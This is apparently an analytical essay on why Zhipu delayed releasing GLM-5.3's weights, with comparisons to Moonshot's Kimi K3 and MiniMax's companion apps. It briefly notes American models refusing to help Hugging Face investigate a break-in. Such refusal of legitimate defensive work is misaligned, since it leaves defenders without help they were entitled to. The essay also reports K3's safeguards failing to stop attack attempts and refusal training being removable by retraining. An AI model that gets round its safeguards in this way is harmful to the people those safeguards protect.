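Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than the company expected. Both accounts can be true, since a company may train a model for an ability and get more of it than planned.

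GLM-5.3 improved most at turning known flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 such tasks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Zhipu measured these scores itself, but British and American government testers had obtained 24% and 32% for the two older models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This match makes Zhipu's figure for GLM-5.3 more believable.

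The jump in the model's ability to attack computers explains the delay better than Zhipu's stock market listing does. Zhipu was already listed in June, when it published GLM-5.2's weights after three days. By August its owners were much the same, but its model was far better at such attacks.

Government pressure is another possible reason. In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Zhipu's first safety delay came about a month later. But the ministry was reportedly concerned about foreign access, and Zhipu planned to let anyone in the world download the model after two weeks. Pressure from the ministry is therefore a less convincing explanation than the test scores, though officials may have encouraged the company to show some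 caution.

The delay cost Zhipu little revenue. It opened its paid API on 19 August, five days after the launch, at the same price as GLM-5.2, according to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. Zhipu limited the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users but could sell access to the rest. GLM-5.3 was its flagship for 101 days before GLM-5.4 replaced it, and for about 14 of those days Zhipu lost some of the publicity that comes with offering a model for download.

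Zhipu also avoided most of the financing cost of a delay by announcing the model first, so that investors knew its test scores four weeks before the September placement. A company that kept a finished model secret until testing was complete would have taken a greater risk with its share price. Zhipu's shares fell by nearly 4% on launch day, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The shares often move by 10% in a day, so this fall is not evidence that investors punished the delay.

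An announced delay may even help a company impress investors. Zhipu was also advertising GLM-5.3 when it described the model as capable enough to need special precautions. Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu framed the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on access to its Mythos models. In doing so, Zhipu compared itself to one of the leading American developers.

Zhipu said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring do not protect a copy that someone else has downloaded. The refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but a skilled user can retrain the model to remove it. Axios reported that Zhipu acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

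A two-week delay can still be useful, because selected partners could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had it. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. Withholding GLM-5.3 permanently would have kept it from defenders as well as attackers.

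According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic placed lasting limits on their most capable cyber models and require organisations to register to use them. Zhipu withheld its model's weights only temporarily and had published them by the end of August. The model card gives detailed cyber scores but no results from the safety tests that were the reason for the delay. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests found anything, or whether a bad result would have made Zhipu wait longer.

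### Kimi K3, released by a private company

Moonshot faced a similar decision in July. Four days before its deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best American models did much better. Even so, the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

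Moonshot also waited for days, then published the weights. If Wagner is right about GLM-5.3, Moonshot did not publicly justify the wait on safety grounds. Private ownership did not lead it to hold back the model, but it was preparing for a Hong Kong listing, so it had some of the same reasons as Zhipu to keep to its schedule.

Moonshot later became more cautious about cyberattacks, while it was still private. On 29 October, six days after the launch of K3.1 Pro, Concordia AI reported that Kimi now gave less help with them. Kimi's weakness in this area had by then received outside attention for three months. Zhipu and Moonshot both moved towards stronger limits as their models improved, despite their different ownership.

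### Rules that apply to every developer

The Chinese government can restrict a release whoever owns the developer. The commerce ministry called in the listed companies Alibaba and Zhipu and the private company ByteDance, among others. The strictest option considered was reportedly to bar the public release of some models. Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases had continued as of mid-August.

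Chinese officials have reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, open models spread Chinese technical standards abroad and support the country's chipmakers, but Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models. Concordia AI concluded in October that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end open-weight releases.

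A binding rule could make it easier for a listed company to defend a safety delay to shareholders. If Zhipu alone delays a release, Moonshot can get the publicity and the customers. Shareholders would have less reason to complain if every developer had to pass the same test before release, because none would gain by skipping it. However, a listed company may have to tell investors promptly that a regulator has stopped an important launch, while a private one can keep quiet.

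### MiniMax and the ban on virtual partners for minors

MiniMax runs two apps in which users talk to invented characters, Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. In 2026 China banned services that offer minors virtual intimate relationships. The rule still encourages AI companions in principle, within set limits, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The ban is an example of safety reducing revenue, because it protects minors by making companies turn away business.

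MiniMax's likely loss is small. Chinese rules on AI services normally cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and more than 70% of MiniMax's $79 million revenue in 2025 came from outside the mainland, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its mainland sales, including those to businesses, were therefore less than $24 million.

MiniMax's accounts for the first half of 2026 allow a rough estimate of what it could lose. Consumer products brought in about $43 million. If 30% of that came from China, the mainland total was about $13 million, including both Xingye and the Hailuo video app. If minors accounted for a tenth of the mainland total and all of them left, MiniMax would lose $1.3 million, or about 1% of its revenue. If age checks also drove away a fifth of the adult business, the loss would rise to about $3.6 million, or 3% of revenue. The shares for minors and departing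 adults are invented. Even the larger loss, though, would have added only about 1% to MiniMax's adjusted loss of $293 million.

Investors could care more about lost users than lost revenue. In May MiniMax chose to publish user numbers between its regular financial reports, and young users who pay nothing still add to such figures. But as its business moves towards selling model access to developers, investors have less reason to value it by how many people chat with its characters.

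The ban is weak evidence of whether shareholders oppose protecting minors, because Chinese law requires it of listed and unlisted companies alike. Talkie would be a better test, because if MiniMax voluntarily applied the same ban to minors abroad, it would give up revenue in its larger market while foreign rivals remained free to take those users.
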